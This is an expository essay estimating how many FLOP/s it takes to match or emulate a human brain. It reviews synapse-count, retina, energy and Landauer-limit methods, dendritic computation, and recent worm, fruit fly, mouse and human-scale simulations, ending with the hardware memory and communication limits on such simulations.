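Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, such as reading a description of a hard software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. Only the inputs and outputs count. He compares the problem to planning a bridge when you know of only one. If that bridge is brick, counting its bricks tells you how many are enough, though a better design might need fewer. If it is steel, no particular number of bricks is "equivalent" to it. His figures therefore estimate how much computing should be enough with the right software, not how fast the brain itself computes.

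Reproducing a particular person's brain is harder, because the copy must also keep that person's memories. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, give the example of a fruit fly larva's connectome, where manual checks suggested that the reconstruction had missed some synapses. Synaptic connections probably store memories, so similar errors in a human scan could cause something like amnesia, and the emulation might fail as a copy of the person even if it were as intelligent as the original.

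An intelligence explosion requires only that computers match the brain's abilities, while copying people requires reproducing their brains. Ancestor simulations require the simulated people to be conscious, and Carlsmith explicitly leaves consciousness out of his definition of a task. Bostrom assumes only that a copy of a brain detailed down to individual synapses would be conscious, so his high estimate of 10^17 operations per second, which is based on the number of synapses, fits his argument better than the estimate of 10^14 scaled up from the retina.

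### Scaling up from the retina

The retina does the first stage of visual processing and sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, which belong to cells called ganglion cells. Moravec treated each fibre as reporting on edges and movement in one small patch of the scene. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations, and he assumed ten detections per second:

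10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

He reckoned that the brain was about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, rounded this to 100,000, and got 10^14.

The scaling factor is doubtful. Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, but Carlsmith cites another estimate of 0.4 grams, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times as heavy. Scaling by the number of neurons gives a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and scaling by synapses gives 100,000 to a million. Moravec's method therefore gives anywhere from 10^12 to 10^15, depending on the factor used. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle did a similar calculation in 1989 and got 10^12 to 10^14. His low end is also the bottom of the published range.

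The retina also does more than Moravec accounted for. It anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light, and signals when an expected flash doesn't appear. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict how ganglion cells respond to natural images. Carlsmith estimates that two of these networks need 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000 calculations per second. Scaling these estimates up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

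These networks are probably larger than they need to be. One uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. An image classifier that sorts much larger colour pictures into a thousand categories, with roughly human accuracy, uses only half as much computing to process ten pictures a second. Nobody has looked hard for the smallest network that predicts a retina's responses well. Carlsmith treats the high figures as weak evidence.

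### Counting synapses and spikes

The most common method multiplies the number of synapses by the firing rate and by some number of operations per spike. Merkle took 10^15 synapses at ten impulses per second and got 10^16. In 1998 Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. That comes to 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17. Several other authors have made similar calculations. Carlsmith points out that a flaw in the method would make all these estimates wrong, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

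A hundred spikes per second is almost certainly too high as an average. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has only enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. Even with assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 would use more than the whole body. Measured rates have often been higher, perhaps because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. At one spike per second, Bostrom's calculation gives 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second.

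Merkle also estimated the brain's computing from its energy use, without counting the brain's synapses or measuring firing rates. He first estimated the energy a spike dissipates per unit of distance along a nerve fibre. Dividing the brain's power by this figure gives the total distance its spikes can travel per second. Multiplying that distance by the number of synapses per unit of distance gives the number of synaptic operations, which he put at about 2 × 10^15 per second. At that rate, the brain's 20 watts would provide an average of 10^-14 joules per operation. His estimate of 2 × 10^15 is close to the corrected synapse count, which is some reassurance, although both calculations depend on the energy a spike uses.

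### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. He gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms. He also scaled up from parts of the brain whose function computers can approximate, used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, and looked briefly at how fast the brain moves information.

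His mechanistic estimate assumes that a process inside a cell affects behaviour only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model can then leave out everything else. This gives a budget with four parts:

| What the model must cover | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes arriving at synapses | 10^13 per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 | 10^15 per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 |
| Each neuron's "decision" to fire | 10^11 neurons × 100 FLOP/s = 10^13 | 10^11 neurons × 10^6 FLOP/s = 10^17 |
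| Learning | below 10^13 | 10^17 |
| Other kinds of signal | small | small |

The low figure for synapses is based on simulating each spike as one addition, which raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. The high figure includes the computation needed to model how the effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates at 40 FLOP, plus a margin for other complications.

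The low estimate for computing whether a neuron fires is based on a simple threshold-like function, of the kind used in artificial neural networks, evaluated a hundred times a second. The high estimate is based on the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a cell's membrane, which takes 120 FLOP per neuron for every tenth of a millisecond. A simplified model by Eugene Izhikevich falls in between. It reproduces many kinds of firing pattern with 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

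The similar ranges in the table are not independent findings. Carlsmith says he started from one FLOP per spike, added a factor of 10 to 100 as a cushion, and noted how much else the cushion would cover. The estimates also depend heavily on counting computation at a synapse only when a spike reaches it. A computer that had to update every synapse every millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

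He judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, which is in the middle of the range. He finds the reasons for going lower more persuasive than the reasons for going higher, partly because the same method would greatly overestimate the capacity of a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 processor has 2 × 10^10 transistors and about 10^9 clock ticks per second. Somebody who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that it performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, some 200,000 times less.

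Counting synapses might be the same kind of mistake. In local networks of thousands of neurons, most of the activity seems to vary along only about ten dimensions, which suggests a lot of redundancy. But a model at the wrong level could also leave out something essential. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him probably leaned towards lower requirements.

### Two weaker checks

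Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex starts with the 10^10 FLOP/s that an efficient image classifier uses to process ten pictures a second. In his middle case, he assumes that fully human-level classification takes a hundred times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10^12 by those fractions gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He admits that he made up the inputs, and doubts there is an answer to what share of the cortex a classifier replaces.

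AI Impacts made the communication estimate using a benchmark that measures how many links per second a computer can follow through a large random network. If neurons are the points in the network and synapses are the links, the brain follows 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 links per second. Eight supercomputers typically performed about 530 FLOP for each link they could follow. Multiplying the brain's link rate by this ratio gives 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

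This is not independent support, because the number of links followed is the number of spikes crossing synapses under another name. The estimate also depends on which resource is compared. On rough figures from the computer scientist Paul Christiano, a single V100 moves data faster than a brain does, which suggests that its 10^14 FLOP/s is enough. But holding one byte per synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, with a combined speed of 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

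### The energy ceiling

The brain runs on about 20 watts at a temperature of 310 K, where the Landauer limit for erasing one bit is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10^-21 joules

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit (about 3 × 10^-21 joules), gives about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. Sandberg published a higher figure in 2016, 1.6 × 10^22, because he put the limit at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. He probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2 in the formula instead of the natural logarithm, which would give his value.

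Reading the result as a ceiling on FLOP/s takes two more assumptions:

- A useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average.
- One FLOP is enough to reproduce what such an operation achieves.

Either assumption could be false. The brain could compute reversibly, performing many operations for each bit it erases, or it could contain some physical process that uses little energy but takes many FLOP to imitate. If the brain's operations were ordinary 8-bit FLOP, each would erase at least 8 bits, which would lower the ceiling to 9 × 10^20 FLOP per second. With present multiplier circuits, which erase around 512 bits per operation, the ceiling would be about 10^19.

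The best support for the ceiling hardly depends on Landauer's limit, since the brain shows little sign of operating near that minimum. A spike in the cortex dissipates tens of billions of times kT, and a molecule of ATP, which cells use to carry energy, releases about 25 kT. Twenty watts is therefore enough for about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which implies a ceiling of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

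Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain's abilities takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but he doesn't regard this as a hard physical bound. Michael Frank, a researcher in reversible computing, told him that some nearly reversible processes might play a part in the brain's computation. But Frank saw no evidence that biology does anything like what designers of reversible computers are attempting.

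### Levels of detail for an emulation

The ceiling doesn't apply to emulation, since a computer may need enormous amounts of arithmetic to simulate chemistry that uses almost none of the brain's resources. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom considered eleven levels of detail. The computing requirement for each level is the number of things to be simulated multiplied by the computation needed to simulate each one. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute, where both men worked, used the same method. The table gives six of the levels. Its last column assumes 10^15 FLOP/s for each H100 processor and ignores memory.

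| Level | What the model follows | FLOP/s | H100 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 |
| Spiking neural network | Each neuron's spikes and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 1,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, ion concentrations and voltages across the membrane | 10^22 | 10 million |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 | 10 billion |
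| Protein complexes | Also the states of groups of proteins | 10^27 | 1 trillion |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of individual molecules | 10^43 | 10^28 |

AI Impacts reports that participants at the workshop behind the roadmap thought the spiking, electrophysiological and metabolic levels were the most plausible levels of detail for an emulation. A spiking network would be enough if what makes a person who they are depends only on the wiring, the synapse strengths and how each cell fires. The electrophysiological level would be needed if parts of a neuron compute separately, and the metabolic level if slow chemical changes also carry information that the emulation must keep.

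This was an informal poll of people who had chosen to attend a workshop on brain emulation. The estimates are also rough. Carlsmith notes that the figure for spiking networks doesn't fit the method used elsewhere in the roadmap. By that method, 10^15 entities at 10 FLOP each, updated 1,000 times a second, would take 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the published figure.

Bostrom's argument can still hold if brains must be simulated at the metabolic level. Human history contains about 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of life, so simulating it at 10^25 FLOP/s per brain takes 1.5 × 10^45 FLOP. His planet-sized computer could do that in 25 minutes if each of its operations were equivalent to one FLOP, and could simulate a million histories in about 48 years. The best conventional chips, limited to the power a planet can radiate as heat, would take about 475 years for one history and 475 million years for a million.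 At the level of single molecules, even Bostrom's machine would need nearly 50 trillion years per history, and the argument would fail. Forecasts of emulated workers are much more sensitive to the level of detail, since going from the spiking level to the metabolic one raises the hardware for a single worker from a thousand processors to ten billion.

### Computation in dendrites

Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input. A point neuron model treats the whole cell as one unit that adds up its inputs, but real dendrites can combine inputs in more complicated ways and produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computing it takes to model whether a neuron fires.

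The most striking evidence that simulating a neuron takes a lot of computing comes from David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, at each millisecond, the output of a detailed compartment model of one kind of cortical neuron, in which many electrically linked parts have their own voltages. A good fit required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. The difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse whose response depends on the local voltage as well as on the incoming signal. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

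Carlsmith calculated how much computing the large network needs. Its first layer takes 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels, or about 5.7 million multiplications, each paired with an addition. The other six layers together take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million. The total is roughly 10 million for each simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s if each multiplication and each addition counts as one FLOP. Running one such network for each of 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

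Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network might do as well, and released their data so others could look for one. They had also trained the network to predict exact spike times and voltages, and it isn't clear that the rest of the brain needs such precision. Simpler models have done fairly well on related problems. In 2003 a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the output of another detailed neuron model, and a single layer explained 82%. Even if predicting a neuron takes a large network, that doesn't mean the neuron can do everything the network can.

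Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Carlsmith's report, suggested another reply based on the shape of dendrites. Suppose a point neuron adds 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies one nonlinear function, such as a threshold, that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If the neuron instead has ten branches that each add 100 inputs and apply their own nonlinear function, and the cell body combines the ten results, the total rises only to 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more junctions than inputs, which limits the increase to a factor of about 11.

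This argument is less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes a model that already does computation for every input at every time step. Carlsmith's own budget counts computation only when a spike arrives. If the branches need updating every millisecond even when no spike has arrived, having 100 to 1,000 of them per neuron could multiply the computation required by a similar factor.

The result by Beniaguev and colleagues seems to be a bigger problem for emulating a brain than for matching its abilities. If Christiano is right about ATP, the brain can't do anything like 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s of useful work, but faithfully copying its neurons' voltages might still take that much. Their network was already a shortcut, since it ran about 2,000 times faster than the compartment model it imitated. Carlsmith very loosely estimates that running such compartment models for the whole brain would take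 10^24 FLOP/s.

### Chemical signals, glia and learning

Besides the transmitters that cross synapses, neurons release many chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid and change how whole groups of cells behave. These chemicals clearly affect thought and mood, but most of them act slowly and imprecisely. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a common type. Carlsmith therefore expects them to add little to the computing needed to match the brain's abilities. The neuroscientist Eve Marder cautioned him that slow and fast processes interact, and a model that had to update all the slow variables as often as the fast ones would need far more computing.

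Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons, though textbooks long gave a mistaken ratio of ten to one. Some glia do process information. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes add up evidence that the fish's efforts are failing and make it change its behaviour. If modelling a glial cell took as much computation as modelling a neuron, including glia would only double the total. On one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% of the energy of a neuron, which suggests that glia do less of the computing. But a human astrocyte may be in contact with some two million synapses, so an estimate based on cell counts could be too low.

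Electrical synapses, which pass current directly from one cell to another, might need a disproportionate share of the computing in a brain simulation. A model has to update a chemical synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second, but it may have to update an electrical synapse every millisecond. Electrical synapses would then take up most of the computing unless they were a thousand times rarer than chemical ones.

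The computing needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the brain learns. The simplest rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side, at perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computing needed to run one. A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones, and might multiply the computing needed by 2 to 30. All of these fit within 100 FLOP per spike. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may also tune its ion channels, which would raise the estimate because they far outnumber synapses.

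Changes over weeks and years should add little to the computing a brain needs, because they are rare. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appeared and disappeared over two weeks. Even a very large calculation for each change would add little compared with the computing needed for 10^14 spikes a second.

An emulation that has to remain the same person for decades may need to model the brain's chemistry. Linssen and Koene describe evidence that lasting memories depend on making new proteins and on signalling networks inside the cell. They also discuss the COMT gene, whose variants affect how quickly the brain breaks down dopamine and are associated with differences in working memory. A model without this chemistry might behave correctly for an hour and then gradually stop resembling the original.

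### The quantum objection

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that consciousness arises from quantum states in microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. Penrose also argues that the physical process involved can't be computed. If he is right, no number of FLOP/s would be enough to simulate it. If neurons instead performed ordinary quantum computations, a quantum computer could in principle simulate them, but a conventional one might need an impossibly large amount of computing power.

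The usual reply is that the brain is too warm and crowded for quantum computation. A quantum computation works only while its combination of states stays isolated, and collisions with nearby molecules destroy that combination, a process called decoherence. In *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that decoherence would take about 10^-13 seconds for microtubules and as little as 10^-20 seconds for the ions involved in a neuron's firing. The brain's relevant activity takes between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten orders of magnitude longer.

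Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled a different kind of state from the one they proposed. Their correction raised the estimated time to between 10^-5 and 10^-4 seconds. That is still too short, so they relied on further protective mechanisms inside the cell to make up the difference. The proposal therefore depends on several unproven assumptions all being true. Carlsmith sets it aside, as do most people who estimate the brain's computing needs.

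Microtubules also appear in estimates that don't involve quantum computing. Carlsmith reports that Jack Tuszynski, one of Hameroff's co-authors, got 10^21 FLOP/s by counting the possible state changes in microtubules' protein units. This count shows how often the units could change state, but gives little evidence about whether those changes contribute to thought.

### Measurements that could narrow the range

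Better counts of synapses and less biased recordings of firing rates could remove perhaps only one or two orders of magnitude of uncertainty, and they can't show how much computation a neuron does with each spike.

That would require delivering chosen patterns of input to all of a living neuron's synapses and recording its output. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, told Carlsmith that researchers can activate individual dendritic spines in a dish, even several in sequence. They can't yet control or record all of a cell's inputs, and a neuron in a dish may behave differently from one in a working brain. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, teaching a real cortical neuron to do something their seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates, but Christiano was very sceptical that it would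 work.

The retina is good for testing simpler models, because researchers know roughly what it does and can control its input and measure its output. They could look for the smallest network that predicts the retina's signals to a given accuracy, over the full range of light and movement that an eye encounters. Existing studies mostly report how accurate a network is, without trying to reduce the computing it needs.

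Recent work has not settled on a number either. Linssen and Koene give no new total for the whole brain, but they explain how the computing required depends on choices that modellers often make by rule of thumb. Halving the time step typically doubles the computing, and each number can be stored in 64 bits or as few as one. A detailed neuron model may have thousands of compartments. Modellers can merge these step by step, but the error grows gradually, and there is no established rule for when to stop.

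More data alone may not be enough. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s, in which they could observe and alter anything. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processed information. Linssen and Koene instead propose testing emulations on many skills as well as on their neural activity, and choosing the model that scores best for a given amount of computing. Researchers could then remove one kind of detail at a time and repeat the tests to see which details are worth the computing they require, but only once they have a working emulation.

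## What simulations of nervous systems have achieved

Nobody has built a working emulation of any animal, not even of a worm with about 300 neurons. Researchers have built simulations, and the largest now contain as many neurons as a human brain. Size is a poor guide to how much researchers can learn from them, because models of brains larger than a fruit fly's mostly test the computers that run them. Researchers can check models of the worm and the fruit fly neuron by neuron, because biologists have mapped the worm's whole nervous system and the fly's whole brain.

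### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and roughly 6,700 synapses. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and the web version of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts about ten reconstructions from individual worms. Researchers have connected model neurons to a simulated body in a simulated environment, and these models reproduce some of the worm's basic behaviours. One modern graphics processor has more than enough power to run them.

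More computing power would not help much with emulating the worm. The best recordings cover only about half of its neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that a highly predictive model learned purely from recordings would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist. The wiring is also a weaker guide to activity than one might expect, because some signals bypass the synapses. The worm fits Chalmers's view that software would be a bigger bottleneck than hardware, since it still has not been emulated even though the hardware is cheap and the connectome has been available for decades.

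### A fruit fly brain with one adjustable number

In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier release of this map into a working model of 127,400 neurons. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, among the simplest point neurons that spike. Each has a voltage v and an input g, which change as follows:

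dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) ÷ 20 ms

dg/dt = −g ÷ 5 ms

When a neuron fires, g in every neuron it contacts rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse between them if the firing neuron is excitatory, or falls by that amount if it is inhibitory. A neuron fires and resets when its voltage climbs from its resting value of −52 millivolts to −45. The 0.275 is the model's only free parameter. Everything else came from the connectome, from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter, or from earlier measurements and models.

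In the main test, which concerned feeding, Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis. MN9 fired in every run with the real wiring, but in one run out of 100 when the connection strengths were shuffled. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would drive MN9, and 10 of them did, as did 4 of the other 95.

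That makes the model right about 95% of the time, but a model that always predicted "no effect" would have scored 87%, because only 14 of the 106 types had any effect. Getting 10 out of 11 positive predictions right is much more impressive. Across all 164 testable predictions, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% without the light-activation screen. One of them went against the accepted view. Biologists had suggested that a certain class of taste neurons attracts flies to mild salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it.

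The model did badly on some inhibitory cells because every neuron in it is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting one often changes nothing. It also failed on a cell type called Usnea, which further experiments suggested works through neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the model leaves out. Wiring and point neurons can account for much of a simple reflex, but hunger, mood and learning depend much more on what the model omits.

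In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) fitted the fly model onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. These neuromorphic chips have many small processors, each with its own memory, that send each other spikes. The team merged synapses that link the same two neurons, leaving about 15 million connections. The chips ran the model orders of magnitude faster than the conventional simulator. Because the team checked the output against other simulations, the result is evidence about simulation speed but not new evidence about flies.

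### The embodied fly of March 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating under the control of a simulated brain. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest and describes connecting Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When a virtual leg touches sugar, the software activates the corresponding taste neurons in the brain model. At the end of the interval, it reads a handful of descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "turn left". Controllers already trained to imitate real flies then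 move the legs, which changes what the fly senses next.

A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons. Eon's staff used only a few, and chose by hand how strongly each should affect movement. They also included a model of the fly's visual system, but call its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the simulated fly does.

The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that about 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord turn the brain's commands into steps, and that Eon's fly has none of them. Walking and grooming are already built into the virtual body, so the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the brain model and made the fly groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. This seems right, so the video is very weak evidence about the brain model. This criticism doesn't affect Shiu's earlier results, which needed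 no virtual body.

Some of Eon's advisers objected to the word "uploaded". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, as having advised against the claim "unless you had damn good evidence". Andregg replied that there are different levels of uploading. But by that standard, Shiu's 2024 model would already have counted as a partial upload.

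Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) credits the embodied fly with 91% accuracy in its behaviour, but that figure is Shiu's score for predictions about the model without a body. *The Fly in the Machine* correctly states that the fly cannot remember anything, because its synapses have fixed strengths. A newer map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons, should let modellers replace some of the hand-built link between brain and body with real wiring.

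### The mouse cortex

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. In November 2025, a team that included researchers from the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a simulation of the mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It spans 86 connected regions, according to Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation*. The neurons are biophysical models, which represent the cell's electrical mechanisms in much more detail than the fly model does.

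*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulation used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes and ran at an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is about 2% of the speed Carlsmith lists for Fugaku.

The human brain has roughly 9,600 times as many neurons as this model and at least 3,800 times as many synapses. Simulating it in the same detail and at the same speed would therefore take about 4,000 to 10,000 Fugakus, depending on whether neurons or synapses account for most of the computation.

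The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* presents the model as a tool for studying how seizures spread or how brain waves affect attention. These are future uses, and the reliability of the results will depend on how accurately the model is wired. The largest piece of mouse brain with a dense synapse-level map is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, so the modellers must have filled in most of the individual connections from general rules.

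### What "human scale" means

In 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai published the first of the two largest simulations. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors and had 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. The group also used data assimilation, which adjusts a model so that its output fits measurements.

CerebroSim followed in September 2026, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Feng and colleagues built the model from brain scans:

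1. They divided the brain into about 20,000 small volumes and gave each a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter. A volume of cortex holds nearly 900,000 neurons on average, and one of the deeper regions about 46 million.
2. They used a type of scan that shows the direction of nerve fibres to estimate how likely neurons in one volume are to connect to neurons in another.
3. Within these limits they drew the individual connections at random, along with their strengths and delays.
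4. They gave the network leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and added random background input. The synapses never change.

"Human scale" therefore means only that the model has about the right number of neurons. It may have too few synapses, since CerebroSim's count is at the bottom of the usual range of estimates and the Fudan model's is below it. CerebroSim also assigns at random the connections that probably store a person's memories, so it does not emulate anyone, including the people who were scanned.

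Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard for calling a model a brain emulation. It must include at least 95% of the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, represent the variety of cell types, use point neurons or something more detailed, and run at the timescale of spikes. Neither human-scale model follows an accurate synapse map. The fly model does, but it arguably fails to represent the variety of cell types, because it gives every neuron the same electrical properties.

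| Nervous system | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Individual connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 6,700 | Various | One graphics processor is enough | Mapped |
| Fruit fly brain | 127,400 | 50 million | Point neuron | Conventional computer, later 12 Loihi 2 chips | Mapped |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Biophysical | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | Mostly assumed |
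| Human scale, Fudan | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Simple spiking neuron | 14,012 graphics processors | Assumed |
| Human scale, CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neuron | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | Assumed |

Feng and colleagues compared CerebroSim with biology only loosely. They plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons under "normal" and "epilepsy" settings and described the normal pattern as steadier. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and real brain scans. The main computation took about 48 minutes, but they don't say how many seconds of brain activity it covered, so readers can't calculate how much slower than a brain the simulation runs.

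### From neurons to hardware

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates what it would take to run such models in real time, at two levels of detail. The simpler version uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The more complex version splits each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley currents and lets synapses weaken or strengthen over short periods of heavy use. Neither version includes long-term learning, so neither could form new memories. The report also says that a realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments, which would increase the computation required in proportion.

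The method is to count the operations in one update of a neuron or synapse, then multiply by the number of each and by the number of updates per second. A typical simulation updates everything every tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 times a second. Synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of hundreds or thousands, so they usually account for most of the total. For a human brain with 10^14 synapses, at about ten operations per update, that gives

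10^14 × 10,000 × 10 = 10^19 FLOP/s

This rough calculation agrees with Zanichelli and colleagues' figure of about 10^19 FLOP/s for a human brain. They put a mouse brain at 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s. By the same arithmetic, a fly needs about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a small fraction of one H100's capacity.

A simulation must also keep the current state of every synapse in fast memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes 1 to 2 terabytes for a mouse and 1 to 3 petabytes (1,000 to 3,000 terabytes) for a human. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and holds 80 gigabytes. Simulating a mouse brain would therefore take 5 to 10 H100s for the arithmetic but 13 to 25 for the memory. A human brain would take about 10,000 for the arithmetic and 12,500 to 37,500 for the memory.

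More efficient software widens the gap between the hardware needed for memory and for arithmetic. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, and Carlsmith counted synaptic operations the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to cut the arithmetic by a couple of orders of magnitude or more, though less in busy, densely connected networks. The arithmetic for a human brain might then need only a hundred H100s, but the memory would still need more than 12,000. The estimate of 1,000 H100s for Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network also leaves out memory. This omission alone could easily make estimates of digital populations ten times too high when they divide the available FLOP/s by the FLOP/s per brain.

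Hardware on this scale already exists. The first version of xAI's Colossus cluster had 100,000 H100 chips, with about 8 petabytes of memory. In theory, that is enough to simulate two to eight human brains at this level of detail, if the chips could exchange data fast enough.

### The memory wall

Over the past few decades, every two years the peak arithmetic speed of chips has grown about 3-fold, the speed at which they read memory 1.6-fold, and the speed of the connections between chips 1.4-fold. This growing gap is called the memory wall. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement takes under 13 years for arithmetic, 29 years for memory speed and 41 years for the connections.

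Memory capacity has also fallen behind arithmetic speed. In 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory and a speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. El Capitan, an American supercomputer completed two decades later, has 5.4 petabytes and a speed of 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Speed grew about 42,000-fold between the two machines, while memory grew 540-fold. Moravec's method of dating machine intelligence will therefore predict brain simulation too early if it is based on arithmetic speed alone.

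This affects brain simulations more than most programs. A spike is a small message that has to reach thousands of destinations across the machine, and it needs very little arithmetic when it arrives. The average message in CerebroSim is 357 bytes, but LineShine's network is efficient only with packets of several thousand bytes. Sent individually, these messages would use only about 4% of the network's capacity. CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s theoretical peak of the nodes it ran on.

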